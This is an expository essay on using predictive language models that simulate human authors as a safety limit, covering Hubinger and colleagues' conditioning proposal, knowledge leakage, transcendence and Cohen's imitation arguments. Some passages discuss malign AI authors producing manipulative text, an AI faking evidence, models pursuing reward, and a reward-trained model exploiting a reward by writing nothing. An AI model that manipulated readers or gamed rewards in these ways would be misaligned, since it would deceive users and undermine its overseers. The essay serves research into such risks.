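# Whether simulating a human keeps a language model within human knowledge and ability

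## The proposal to limit a model by having it predict humans

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until it predicts a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations well. People wrote most of that collection, so such a model can continue a text as a particular kind of person, or a specific individual, would. Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have proposed using this ability as a safeguard. If a very capable model only predicts what some human would write, its output might stay within what that human could know and do, even if the model has learned far more than any human could.

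Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues wrote the fullest statement of the proposal, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, in January 2023, and took most of their examples from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The paper builds on shorter pieces from 2022, including *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* by Lucassen and colleagues, which discussed how people might use powerful predictive models to reduce the risks from AI. It is a poor guide to today's models, which have had a great deal of further training of other kinds.

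### Predictive models and conditioning

Developers now train language models in two phases, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defines. In pre-training, the model learns only to predict how documents continue, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. The result is called a post-trained model, and all the familiar chatbots are of this type.

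Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a base model is a predictive model in a fairly strong sense, meaning that it has learned something about the world and about how the world produces text, and uses both to make predictions. They compared this to predicting a camera's next picture, which requires some idea of both the scene and the camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turned the world into training data, including what people put on the internet, what a scraper collected and what a filter removed. They rejected the more modest view that a model simulates one author at a time, because what a person writes depends on their surroundings, and a good predictor has to represent those too. The model may therefore have information that the author lacks.

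Conditioning means fixing some text as observed and having the model predict what would follow it. In the notation of probability:

P(next text | observed text) = Σ P(next text | w, observed text) × P(w | observed text)

The sum runs over possible states of the world, w, which include who is writing, when, for whom, and what has been going on around them. The last factor is an inference from the text back to the circumstances that would have produced it. The formula is a way of thinking about what a good predictor approximates, not a description of the calculations inside the network. The inference depends heavily on what the model has already learned. In one of the paper's examples, the observed text reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one whose training data revealed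 that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

The usual way to condition a model is with a prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on selected text or with selected rewards) can do the same when the observation is too long for a prompt or too hard to write down.

A user can condition a model on observations but not on facts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the user can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief could produce the same picture by putting a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, the words "New York Times" above an article are compatible with both a real article and a parody. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced an essay saying that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, ARC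 being a research group that works on the problem, the model produced a report announcing a full solution. They noted that this was a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem, and they could not tell whether it was also the model's best attempt at solving it. Dates in prompts are ambiguous too, since a letter headed "3 May 1990" could come from 1990 or from a novel written last year.

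### Why a limit seemed necessary

The proposal was meant to get useful work, such as research on AI safety, from models that might be more capable than the people using them. Nobody had a reliable way to find out what such a model had internally worked out about the world, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A user therefore has trouble checking a brilliant plan from the model, but can influence whose writing the model predicts.

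Hubinger and colleagues judged writing by humans, even rare and unusual ones, fairly safe to read, but not writing by AI systems. Training data contains more and more AI-written text, and a request for extraordinary work can make an AI system the most likely author. Some possible AI authors are malign, and a model that predicts one of them will produce its best guess at text designed to manipulate the reader. This is dangerous even if the model is not superhuman. Nobody should take advice from the human researcher to whom Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model, who sincerely tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do.

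Having the model predict future research does not avoid the difficulty. If misaligned AI systems are likely to exist in the future, the model may be predicting their output. If they are unlikely to exist, the world was fairly safe anyway and the method was little needed. The authors also worried about self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of a fall in a share price that leads people to sell and so makes the price fall. When several predictors model one another, the authors saw no clean way to remove this effect. They concluded that the model should predict only from worlds that contain no powerful AI systems.

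### The proposal step by step

The first step is to obtain a model that is purely a predictor, with no aims of its own. According to the proposal, this should be easier than instilling most other goals, because once a model has a good picture of the world, "predict the next piece of text" takes very little extra to specify. The user then picks a task that humans could do, and chooses the observed text so that humans working without AI are by far its most likely source. Finally, the user reads the prediction and acts on it.

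Choosing the text is the hard part. One option is to include news of events that would slow AI progress, such as ruined chip factories or a collapse in funding. Another is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in both. News is an observation, so it can lower the probability of an AI author, but not to zero. And if the filter misses some AI-written pages, the rule "never predict AI text" no longer fits the training data.

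The people whose writing the model predicts need not exist. In a modest version from the paper, the model repeatedly predicts one real researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood, so the user receives a long run of that researcher's best days. The proposal differs from imitation learning, in which developers train a model to copy the behaviour of particular people. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it copies, but a predictor could produce work that no human in its training data had produced, by predicting humans who would exist under the stated conditions. Neither could produce work that is beyond any possible human.

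### Asking for less

The last remedy the paper discusses is to ask the model for less. The simplest rule is never to request anything better than a human would be likely to write. A refined version uses what the paper calls the capability elicitation frontier, where the request matches the best output the model can produce. Asking for more than that often still elicits the model's best output, but it makes an AI author more probable without improving the output further. The paper suggests listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring the quality of the output at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves. By this rule, nobody should prompt for a full solution to the alignment problem until a model exists that could produce one.

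The precautions needed to prompt a model safely change as models improve. At first, any way of prompting is safe because the model has no dangerous abilities to bring out. In the next stage, careful conditioning is necessary and may be enough. After that, no known method is safe. The other techniques in the paper are meant to extend the middle stage from the level of a median human up to "max human", which covers any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under ideal conditions in a reasonable time (five years is the suggested limit). That level is well above the ability of any single person.

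Max human is also a ceiling on what the user may safely request. The definition does not make a model perform at the level of the person it is predicting. A request for a mediocre engineer's work is far below max human, but whether the output is mediocre depends on how faithfully the model predicts mediocre engineers.

### Predicting the past

If the problem comes from AI authors, another solution is to have the model predict text from a time when there were none, or only weak ones. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

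One option is to train only on old text and ask only about the period between the end of that text and the present. The relevant probability is then the one a reader of the old text would have assigned to powerful AI already existing, which is lower than today's. The drawbacks are less training data and a narrower range of questions. One suggestion for reducing them was to assemble large data sets early, before AI-written text became common, for later models to use. Researchers have since built models of roughly this kind, here called vintage models, which are trained from scratch on nothing later than a chosen date. Even a vintage model has one clue about later history, which is its own existence. If it can detect its own size or design, it has evidence about the state of computing after its texts end.

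The alternative is to train on everything and then condition on an earlier time. This keeps all the data and lets users ask far more questions. The authors thought it would be very promising if it worked, since users could simulate long stretches of research in pasts where AI never arrived. But the model has to set aside what it has learned about what really happened. Suppose a model has training data up to 2022 and its prompt reports a nuclear war in 2020, to use the authors' example. The model might treat this as a request for an alternative past, but it might equally treat the text as fiction or as evidence that some AI system has tampered with the record. Or its training might favour the real course of events so strongly that only very small departures are possible. A prompted cutoff, which is an instruction to answer as if nothing after a given date were known, is a simpler, related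 method with the same problem.

The paper has only slight evidence on how models handle dates, and it is not encouraging. When told to write from a future year, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present. A related model, asked to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, often rejected those dated after 2022 but accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. These were informal trials with models that are now very old. The paper lists the general question among its open problems and suggests an experiment in which a passage from an electromagnetism textbook in the training data is changed to have seven spatial dimensions. The model might continue with correct seven-dimensional physics, science fiction, or the original textbook text.

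Predicting the past was also meant to deal with self-fulfilling predictions, since nothing written now can alter 1990. For this to work, the model has to represent that it is not in the past, or it might treat its predictions as able to influence events. The real date therefore has to be represented in the model but absent from the text it writes, which is harder to get right than leaving the model with no information about the date.

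### What the authors doubted, and what has changed since

Hubinger and colleagues did not present this approach as a permanent solution. They wrote that conditioning essentially cannot safely get a model to do a task beyond any conceivable human society, because the request all but guarantees that the model will predict an AI system doing it. They hoped that the first models able to transform the world would not exceed the abilities of such a society, and that people could use those models to help make the next ones safe. They also recognized that one careless user with the same model could undo everyone else's precautions.

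The other large doubt in the paper was about post-training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. This might leave a predictive model with a particular condition built in, or it might produce a model that pursues reward in its own right. The paper described the first outcome as plausible but uncertain. If the model pursues reward instead, choosing the right condition gives no protection.

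Three years later the answer is still mixed. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think it useful to regard a chatbot as a character that the underlying model simulates. But they find the strict view, that fine-tuning is only conditioning, "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". In one experiment, they wrote an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a puzzle about dice (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the message, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as an accurate predictor of coin flips would. The assistant's preferences therefore affected the post-trained model's output even when it was continuing a human's text. However,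 Marks and colleagues also report that post-trained models often behave much like base models when the input does not look like a chat. They expect much heavier post-training to weaken this resemblance, although they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

### Three different bounds

"Keeping the model within human limits" can mean three things, and each needs its own argument. The simulated author is the person whose writing the model predicts. The knowledge bound is the claim that the output contains only what the simulated author could have known. The skill bound is the claim that the output is no better than what the simulated author could have produced. The authorship bound is the claim that the model is predicting a human and not an AI system.

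Each of the three bounds can fail while the other two hold. For example, a model might be asked to predict the notes an ordinary club player wrote on a chess game in 1990. If the notes mention that Garry Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the knowledge bound has failed, even if the chess analysis is as weak as it should be and the model is still predicting a person, though badly. If the notes mention nothing after 1990 but point out a deep combination that this player could never have found, the skill bound has failed. The player knew the rules and could see the board, so finding the combination required more skill but no additional facts. If the notes are as dated and shallow as they should be, but the model produced them by predicting a chess program that imitates club players' commentary, the authorship bound has failed, and a reader could not tell this from the notes.

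Hubinger and colleagues cared most about whether the model predicts text by a human or by a machine. Asking for less makes a human author more likely by keeping requests within human ability, and predicting the past does so by choosing a time with few or no machine authors. But when a model has trained on text from all periods and the user conditions on an earlier date, the predicted author also depends on whether the model excludes later knowledge. If later events still shape the text, the model is not fully predicting the earlier world, and it may still be predicting text by later AI systems.

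### Knowledge leakage

Privileged knowledge is what the model knows and the simulated author could not know. Knowledge leakage is any effect of privileged knowledge on the output. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies models that play survey respondents, and uses the term "knowledge leakage" for a bias in the answers. Here the term covers any simulated author and any effect on the text.

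Leakage is open when the text states something that the author could not have known. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a game. Two mechanics, speaking Spanish, mention a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish is within earshot. When a companion asks what they were talking about, the character says it was a mirror in the warehouse. The model's input included both the Spanish sentence and the fact that the character could not understand it.

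People also have trouble ignoring what they know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) used the phrase "curse of knowledge" for better-informed people's failure to do so, even when it would be in their interest.

Silent leakage shifts an answer without any forbidden fact appearing in it. Lee and colleagues told models to play a consumer who had never heard of an obscure real product, then had them rate that product and an invented one with a similar name. When asked directly in a separate test, the simulated consumers never claimed to know the real products. Yet they rated real products with a good reputation about a third of a point higher than the invented ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that gap may come from the sound of the names, which the researchers could not match perfectly. No single rating looks wrong, so the effect can be detected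 only by comparing many ratings of real products with ratings of invented ones.

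## What a perfect predictor would and would not hold back

Part of the question is pure probability, and a few lines of algebra go a long way towards answering it. Start with a perfect predictor, meaning a model whose probabilities are the best anyone could give after reading all of its training data. Grouping the possible states of the world by who is writing turns the formula for conditioning into a sum over authors:

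P(text | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(text | author, prompt)

An "author" here is a person together with the date and circumstances of writing. The first factor is the model's estimate of who is writing, and the second is what that author would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula of the same form for a machine that learns to copy a person's actions. That formula sums over hypotheses about how the person chooses, with more weight on those that predict the person's past actions well.

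Suppose the prompt leaves no doubt about the author, so that the sum has only one term. Let F be a fact that the author does not know and will not find out while writing. Once the author's circumstances are fixed, the text cannot depend on F:

P(text | author, prompt, F) = P(text | author, prompt)

Knowing F therefore doesn't help predict the text, and letting F affect the prediction makes it worse. Suppose commentators in 1910 were asked whether a European war would begin within five years, and 20% said yes. The model has learned that war came in 1914, but the best prediction of a commentator's answer is still 20% yes. Prediction error is usually measured in nats, where a model that gave probability p to the actual answer has an error of −ln p. If hindsight raised the model's figure to 40%, its average error would rise by about 0.09 nats per answer.

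So the proposal's central idea is sound. A perfect predictor that is certain it is predicting an ignorant person will write ignorantly, however much it has learned. But privileged knowledge can still enter its output through doubt about the author, facts the author would observe, and requests for success.

### Doubt about the author

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the texts that appear to date from 1905 are pastiches by later novelists, and that 10% of those pastiches contain a slip, such as a word that nobody used until the 1950s. A perfect predictor would then include such a slip in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the 1905-style texts it generates. These slips are not prediction errors, because a model that never produced them would assign the wrong probabilities to the texts that exist.

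These leaks cluster because the model infers the author from text that includes its own output. One slip rules out a genuine author from 1905, so the model predicts the rest of the document as the work of a modern writer, who may slip again. The absence of slips is only weak evidence against pastiche, since even a whole document without one lowers its probability only from 5% to about 4.5%.

A prompted cutoff is much less reliable. Nobody in 1905 wrote "answer as if it were 1905", so the instruction is strong evidence of a later author. Any answer to such an instruction in the training data comes from a modern person or an AI system that is pretending. The share of later authors is then close to 100%, and at the same slip rate the model would leak later knowledge in about 10% of outputs. The algebra gives no reason to expect even a perfect predictor to keep to a prompted cutoff.

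Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this doubt, although they were mainly concerned with predicting the future. Developers could attach the true date and web address to every training document, and users could then condition on the date tag. Developers would have to keep false tags out of the training data, or the model would learn that the tags are unreliable.

### Facts the author would observe

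An author who is ignorant at the top of the page may have found out by the bottom. Take a chemist in 1905 who is about to measure the melting point of a new compound. The chemist has no idea what it will be, but the thermometer will show roughly the true value. A perfect predictor that has learned the value from later handbooks will therefore put it in the predicted notebook, with a plausible amount of measurement error. In symbols, the text now depends on F, and the prediction is an average over the possible values of F:

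P(text | author, prompt) = Σ P(text | author, prompt, F) × P(F | author, prompt)

The model's knowledge enters through the last factor. The knowledge bound has technically held, since the chemist could have known the reading. But a user can get any measurable fact the model has learned by describing someone who measures it. If the model has not learned the value, it will still write a number, and the text will look the same.

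The proposal relies heavily on this route. In one use that Hubinger and colleagues describe, the user conditions the model on a researcher starting a project and asks for an observation from a year later. The model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered in between, so its prediction would be useless if it held back everything the researcher did not know on the first day.

### Requests for success

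Later observations also change what a predictor should believe about earlier times. If someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, as Hubinger and colleagues put it, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. In the same way, a prompt saying that experts later verified a proof implies that the proof was right when the author wrote it. By Bayes' rule,

P(text | author, verified) ∝ P(text | author) × P(verified | text)

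where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor reflects the author's abilities. The second is the model's own estimate of whether the text would pass, and it can draw on everything the model has learned. Suppose a mathematician has ten possible lines of attack, only one of which works, and would choose among them at random. Without the condition, the model writes the working one 10% of the time. With it, a model that can recognise the working one writes it every time. The mathematician could have written that proof, but it was the model's knowledge that selected it.

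Training data can contain this kind of selection even when no user asks for it. A perfect predictor of the data predicts the texts that survived, and people have more reason to reprint an old forecast if it came true. Suppose 20% of commentators in 1910 predicted war, and correct forecasts were three times as likely to survive as wrong ones. Then 43% of the surviving forecasts would predict war, as would 43% of the model's simulated forecasts, and a reader would think the commentators were unusually far-sighted.

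Reinforcement learning from human feedback may build in a similar condition permanently. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) showed that this procedure approximates a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this view, a chatbot trained on human ratings resembles a predictor that always conditions on people liking the answer. Where raters prefer correct answers, training pushes the model somewhat toward giving them, even when the author it is simulating could not have known them.

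### Authors who knew more than the model

Conditioning on success can only bring out knowledge that the model has. When the people in the training data had information that the model lacks, conditioning on success produces misplaced confidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from records of the expert's choices and winnings, but not of what the expert was told.

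The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once it sees the expert's choice, it correctly predicts a prize. But when the model makes the choice itself, it picks a box at random, treats that pick as if an informed expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although it wins only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, which is no evidence about where the prize was, so the chance of winning stays at one half. They point out that conditioning on a desired goal has the same flaw, because wanting the prize is no evidence about which box holds it.

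*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes how this could happen in a language model. Suppose the model is asked who wrote a research paper and, being unsure, guesses "Maxwell". That name is now part of the text the model is continuing. People usually check a name before they write it, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

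They also tested the effect in a small game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to match a secret code. Ten digits of the code never changed, while the other five varied from game to game and were known only to the expert players. A small model trained on the experts' games became far too confident that its own attempts had worked. The researchers' measure of the gap between its predictions and the true outcomes was 1.386, and it fell to 0.177 after the model was trained further on its own attempts, labelled as successes or failures. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training had removed most of the false confidence without supplying the missing digits.

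Douglas and colleagues found a related weakness in models that predict players of mixed ability. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the training data comes from players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners began with a heart, because few of those who began with a diamond went on to choose two more. A model conditioned on winning will therefore begin with a heart two thirds of the time, because it chooses its first card as if its later choices would also be random.

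Making the model larger would not fix these problems, because it already predicts the training data correctly. Training it on its own successful attempts does help. In noughts and crosses, a model conditioned on winning played first against random opponents, and two rounds of this training raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately leave these weaknesses in place to limit powerful models. All of this evidence comes from toy games, but developers commonly train chatbots on their own outputs, which is the procedure that removed the weaknesses in those games.

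### When the likeliest author is a machine

A perfect predictor weighs all the possible authors of a text, including AI systems, so the same calculation that brings in later knowledge can also bring in ability beyond that of human authors. Hubinger and colleagues compare two prompts that describe an exceptionally strong game of chess, one dated 1990 and the other 2022. The players in the 1990 game were probably brilliant humans, while at least one player in the 2022 game was almost certainly a computer.

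Suppose a model gives a 1% prior probability to an AI author, and the prompt describes work that an AI is 100 times as likely as a human to produce. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99, so the probability of an AI author rises to about 50%. Several passages that are each weak evidence can have the same effect. If an AI is 1.6 times as likely as a human to write each of ten passages, and each passage is independent evidence, together they favour an AI by a factor of about 110.

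Hubinger and colleagues offered one anecdote as evidence that models make this inference. They gave text-davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland essay that ended with the words "This article was written by an AI writer." When they instead asked at the start of the essay who wrote it, the model answered "Sophia". Perhaps the model had inferred a machine author from the style of its own essay. But OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI, and a statement of authorship at the end of an article may itself be typical of machine-written pages. The researchers got different text when they tried again later.

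Their argument about conditioning on unlikely news is more general. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1% to a powerful AI that can fake any evidence already existing, and also 0.1% to a war that halts AI research. A user supplies reports of the war, hoping to rule out AI authors. If the AI would certainly have faked those reports, the AI explains them as well as a war does, and the probability of the AI rises to about 50%. With less likely news, it rises further. However, the result depends heavily on how likely the AI would be to fake these particular reports. If the chance were one in a hundred, the probability of the AI would be only about 1%.

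The same reasoning counts against feeding a model's output back in as a new prompt. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is much less likely to be the work of humans than the same research spread over a year. Hubinger and colleagues therefore preferred many short, separate predictions. But if each prediction has an independent probability p of coming from a malign AI, the user should expect to get one from a malign AI after about 1/p predictions.

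### How little a leak costs in training

Real models are not perfect predictors, so it matters how strongly training discourages the leaks that a perfect predictor would avoid. Let P be the true distribution of documents by authors who never leak. Suppose the model follows P except that, with probability d, it draws a document from some other distribution R that is full of later knowledge:

Q = (1 − d)P + dR

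Since R is never negative, Q(text) is at least (1 − d)P(text) for every text. The extra error that the leaks cause is the average of ln(P/Q) over real documents, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q). It follows that

KL(P‖Q) ≤ −ln(1 − d)

For d = 1%, the bound is about 0.01 nats per document. If a document of a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) has a total error of 2,000 nats, removing the leaks would reduce that error by at most about one part in 200,000. A model that leaked in half of its documents would lose at most 0.69 nats per document. The error depends only on how much probability the model takes away from texts that people did write, so the bound is the same whether R contains letters from 1905 with one modern phrase or letters from 1905 about smartphones.

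Even a slight pressure may eventually have an effect over billions of documents, but it acts on the average error, and a low average can hide large errors in unusual contexts. Let e be the model's average extra error, and let q be the share of training documents that come from some special kind of context. The expected extra error is never negative in any context, so the special contexts contribute at most e to the average, and their own average can be as high as e/q. If e is 0.01 nats and q is 1%, that allows 1 nat per special document, enough for the model to leak in 63% of those documents. If q is one in 10,000, it allows 100 nats, which is no limit in practice. A prompt unlike anything in the training data has a q of essentially zero. These figures are the most that a low average error permits, and a network may well leak much less.

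Cohen and colleagues warn that a good imitator can still do things the person it copies would never do. In unfamiliar circumstances, the imitator cannot predict with certainty what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to acts the person would rule out. Training keeps KL(person‖imitator) small, but KL(imitator‖person) may be infinite.

These small probabilities matter when a reward selects for them. Because Q is at least dR, a model can switch entirely to leaked text and diverge from the original model by at most −ln d, or 4.6 nats when d is 1%. To see whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an openly available base model, to write a student's side of a conversation. They then trained a second model, which started from Mixtral's predictions, to write the teacher's side, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited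 its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. When allowed a divergence of 20 nats, the trained teacher learned to write nothing, and the student's replies were then empty too. At 10 nats, this sometimes happened. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of an event from one in 22,000 to certainty. The researchers doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Mixtral had apparently made this behaviour more probable than it is among real teachers, and training on the reward brought it out. Rewarding accurate answers could bring out leaked knowledge in the same way.

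*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a theoretical remedy. Its imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the human assigns, and uses the probability left over to ask the human for help. Applied to authors, this rule would give an anachronism a probability of zero as long as a genuine author from 1905 was among the plausible candidates. But the calculation is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no leading language model trained this way.

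### Cohen and Yudkowsky on imitating humans

Michael Cohen nevertheless thinks that imitation itself is fairly safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter consider a very capable model trained only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes the model towards good imitation.

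Cohen and Hutter apply the same reasoning to fiction. One worry is that a model will treat its own text as the beginning of a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world, and continue it. Their reply, which depends on the skill bound, is that human novelists do not know how to take over the world. A good imitation of a novelist would therefore describe the takeover in general terms, and the plan would not work if someone tried it.

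Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that human text does not limit a model to human ability, because predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. A model also has to predict, as it goes along, passages that people spent hours writing. And to predict a person's mistakes, it must understand the person well enough to tell which mistakes they will make.

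The two positions are mostly compatible. Yudkowsky describes the ability a model may need in order to predict accurately, while Cohen and Hutter describe what the model does. A grandmaster who could foresee every blunder a beginner will make would write down those blunders if asked to predict the beginner's moves.

The list of primes is an exception, because there the extra ability shows in the output. If a perfect predictor is given a 600-digit number in the format of such a list, it will supply factors that no human could have found from the number alone. A human could have written the same line only by starting with the factors. The number determines its factors, so a capable enough model can work them out, whereas no amount of intelligence would reveal the padlock's missing digits. The skill bound therefore fails, in any sense that matters to the user, whenever authors write down a problem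 whose solution they already know and the model can solve it.

Real models may not go as far in this direction as a perfect predictor would, because a task can reward superhuman ability without producing it. A model with limited computing power, for example, has little to gain from learning to factor enormous numbers that hardly ever appear. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post said the question was academic by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and other kinds of training.

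Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky, that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planner that could pursue its own ends. They reply that this planner works with the simulated person's goals and options. If it calculates which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, nothing gets manufactured unless someone sends the emails. This is a good answer for a model that only produces text for people to read, but a weaker one for a model connected to an email account.

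Cohen and Hutter's main argument also has gaps. No human has taken over the world partly because no human could, so we can learn little from history about what people would do with much greater abilities. The training error from rare outputs has the same small upper limit however strange they are, so the argument gains little from the fact that a takeover would look so unlike human behaviour. The argument also covers only imitation, while chatbots are post-trained as well. In a paper with Bengio and Stuart Russell, Cohen and Hutter found that reward training can bring out behaviour that would rarely appear in an imitator's ordinary output.

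Even for a pure imitator, the argument rules out only things that no human would do. A commentator in 1910 could correctly predict a war in 1914, and a mathematician could happen to try the right method first, so the argument doesn't rule out either.

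## How imitators can outperform the people they imitate

A mathematician may try the right method first only by luck, but a model that imitates such mathematicians may try it first every time. Its work is then better than theirs even though it used no fact they lacked, so it breaks the skill bound. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) named this effect. A model transcends its sources if it learns only to imitate them and still outperforms all of them.

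### Temperature and the likeliest move

Suppose each player in a large group faces a chess position with four legal moves, finding the best move 40% of the time and picking each of the three wrong moves 20% of the time. A model trained on their games learns these frequencies. If it picks its moves at random according to them, it plays exactly as well as the players do.

Whoever runs the model can change how it draws. A setting called temperature, written τ, sharpens or flattens the learned probabilities before each choice:

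P_τ(move) = P(move)^(1/τ) / Σ P(m)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves m. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Lower temperatures shift probability towards moves that were already likely, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely move. In this position, the chance that the model picks the best move is 40% at τ = 1, 57% at 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 100% at zero.

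In effect the players vote on the move, and the best move wins because the remaining votes are split among three wrong ones. Each player is able to find the best move and does so two times in five. But over a game with 40 positions like this one, the probability that a player would choose the best move every time is 0.4^40, which is less than one in a thousand trillion. The model at temperature zero does it in every game.

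### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Zhang and colleagues proved when this can happen in an idealized setting, where each expert is equally likely to answer any given question and the model learns the average of their answers perfectly. At τ = 1 the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. A low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if

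score(likeliest answers) > score(best expert)

where the left side is the model's average score when it always gives its likeliest answer.

Sampling at τ = 1 therefore seems to be a simple way to preserve the skill bound, but it may not be enough for a post-trained model, because post-training can itself concentrate probability on favoured answers.

The condition fails when the experts share their errors. Suppose one wrong move is so tempting that the players choose it 50% of the time, while they choose the best move 40% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. At temperature zero, the model chooses the tempting wrong move every time. If 60% of positions have a tempting wrong move like this and the rest resemble the first example, the model finds the best move in 40% of positions, as often as the players do. If more positions were like this, the model would play worse than the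 players.

### The chess experiments

The developers of Maia, a family of chess models, had noticed the effect earlier. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) explains that each version learned from players in a narrow range of ratings on Lichess, a free chess site, and plays the move it gives the highest probability. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote that every version plays better than the people it learned from. They compared each version to a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports a Lichess blitz rating of 1487 for the version trained on players rated about 1100.

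Zhang and colleagues gave the first controlled demonstration. They trained models of 50 million parameters on text records of Lichess games from 2023, leaving out every game with a player rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models received no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules. They lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels.

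At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the model capped at 1000, this is a gain of about 500 points, enough to expect a score of about 95% against a player rated 1000. Neither model beat its cap at temperatures near 1. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players choose reasonable moves until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

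Zhang and colleagues think that the 1500 model gained nothing because stronger players' moves vary less. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves did vary less under the higher caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. But the two successful models levelled off at about the same rating, so 1500 may also be close to the highest rating a small model can reach when it isn't given the board position.

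They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could. A committee that voted on every move would get the same benefit. This kind of transcendence exceeds the skill bound for an individual but probably stays within "max human", whose definition allows for a group of highly capable people.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. To test them, they took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. They then generated training texts from simulated experts, each with a different set of correct and incorrect beliefs.

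Skill denoising is the voting effect from the chess example. In an experiment on this effect, every expert knew the same proportion of the facts and had an independently chosen false belief in place of each of the others. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' accuracy.

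Skill selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that the model can outperform both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

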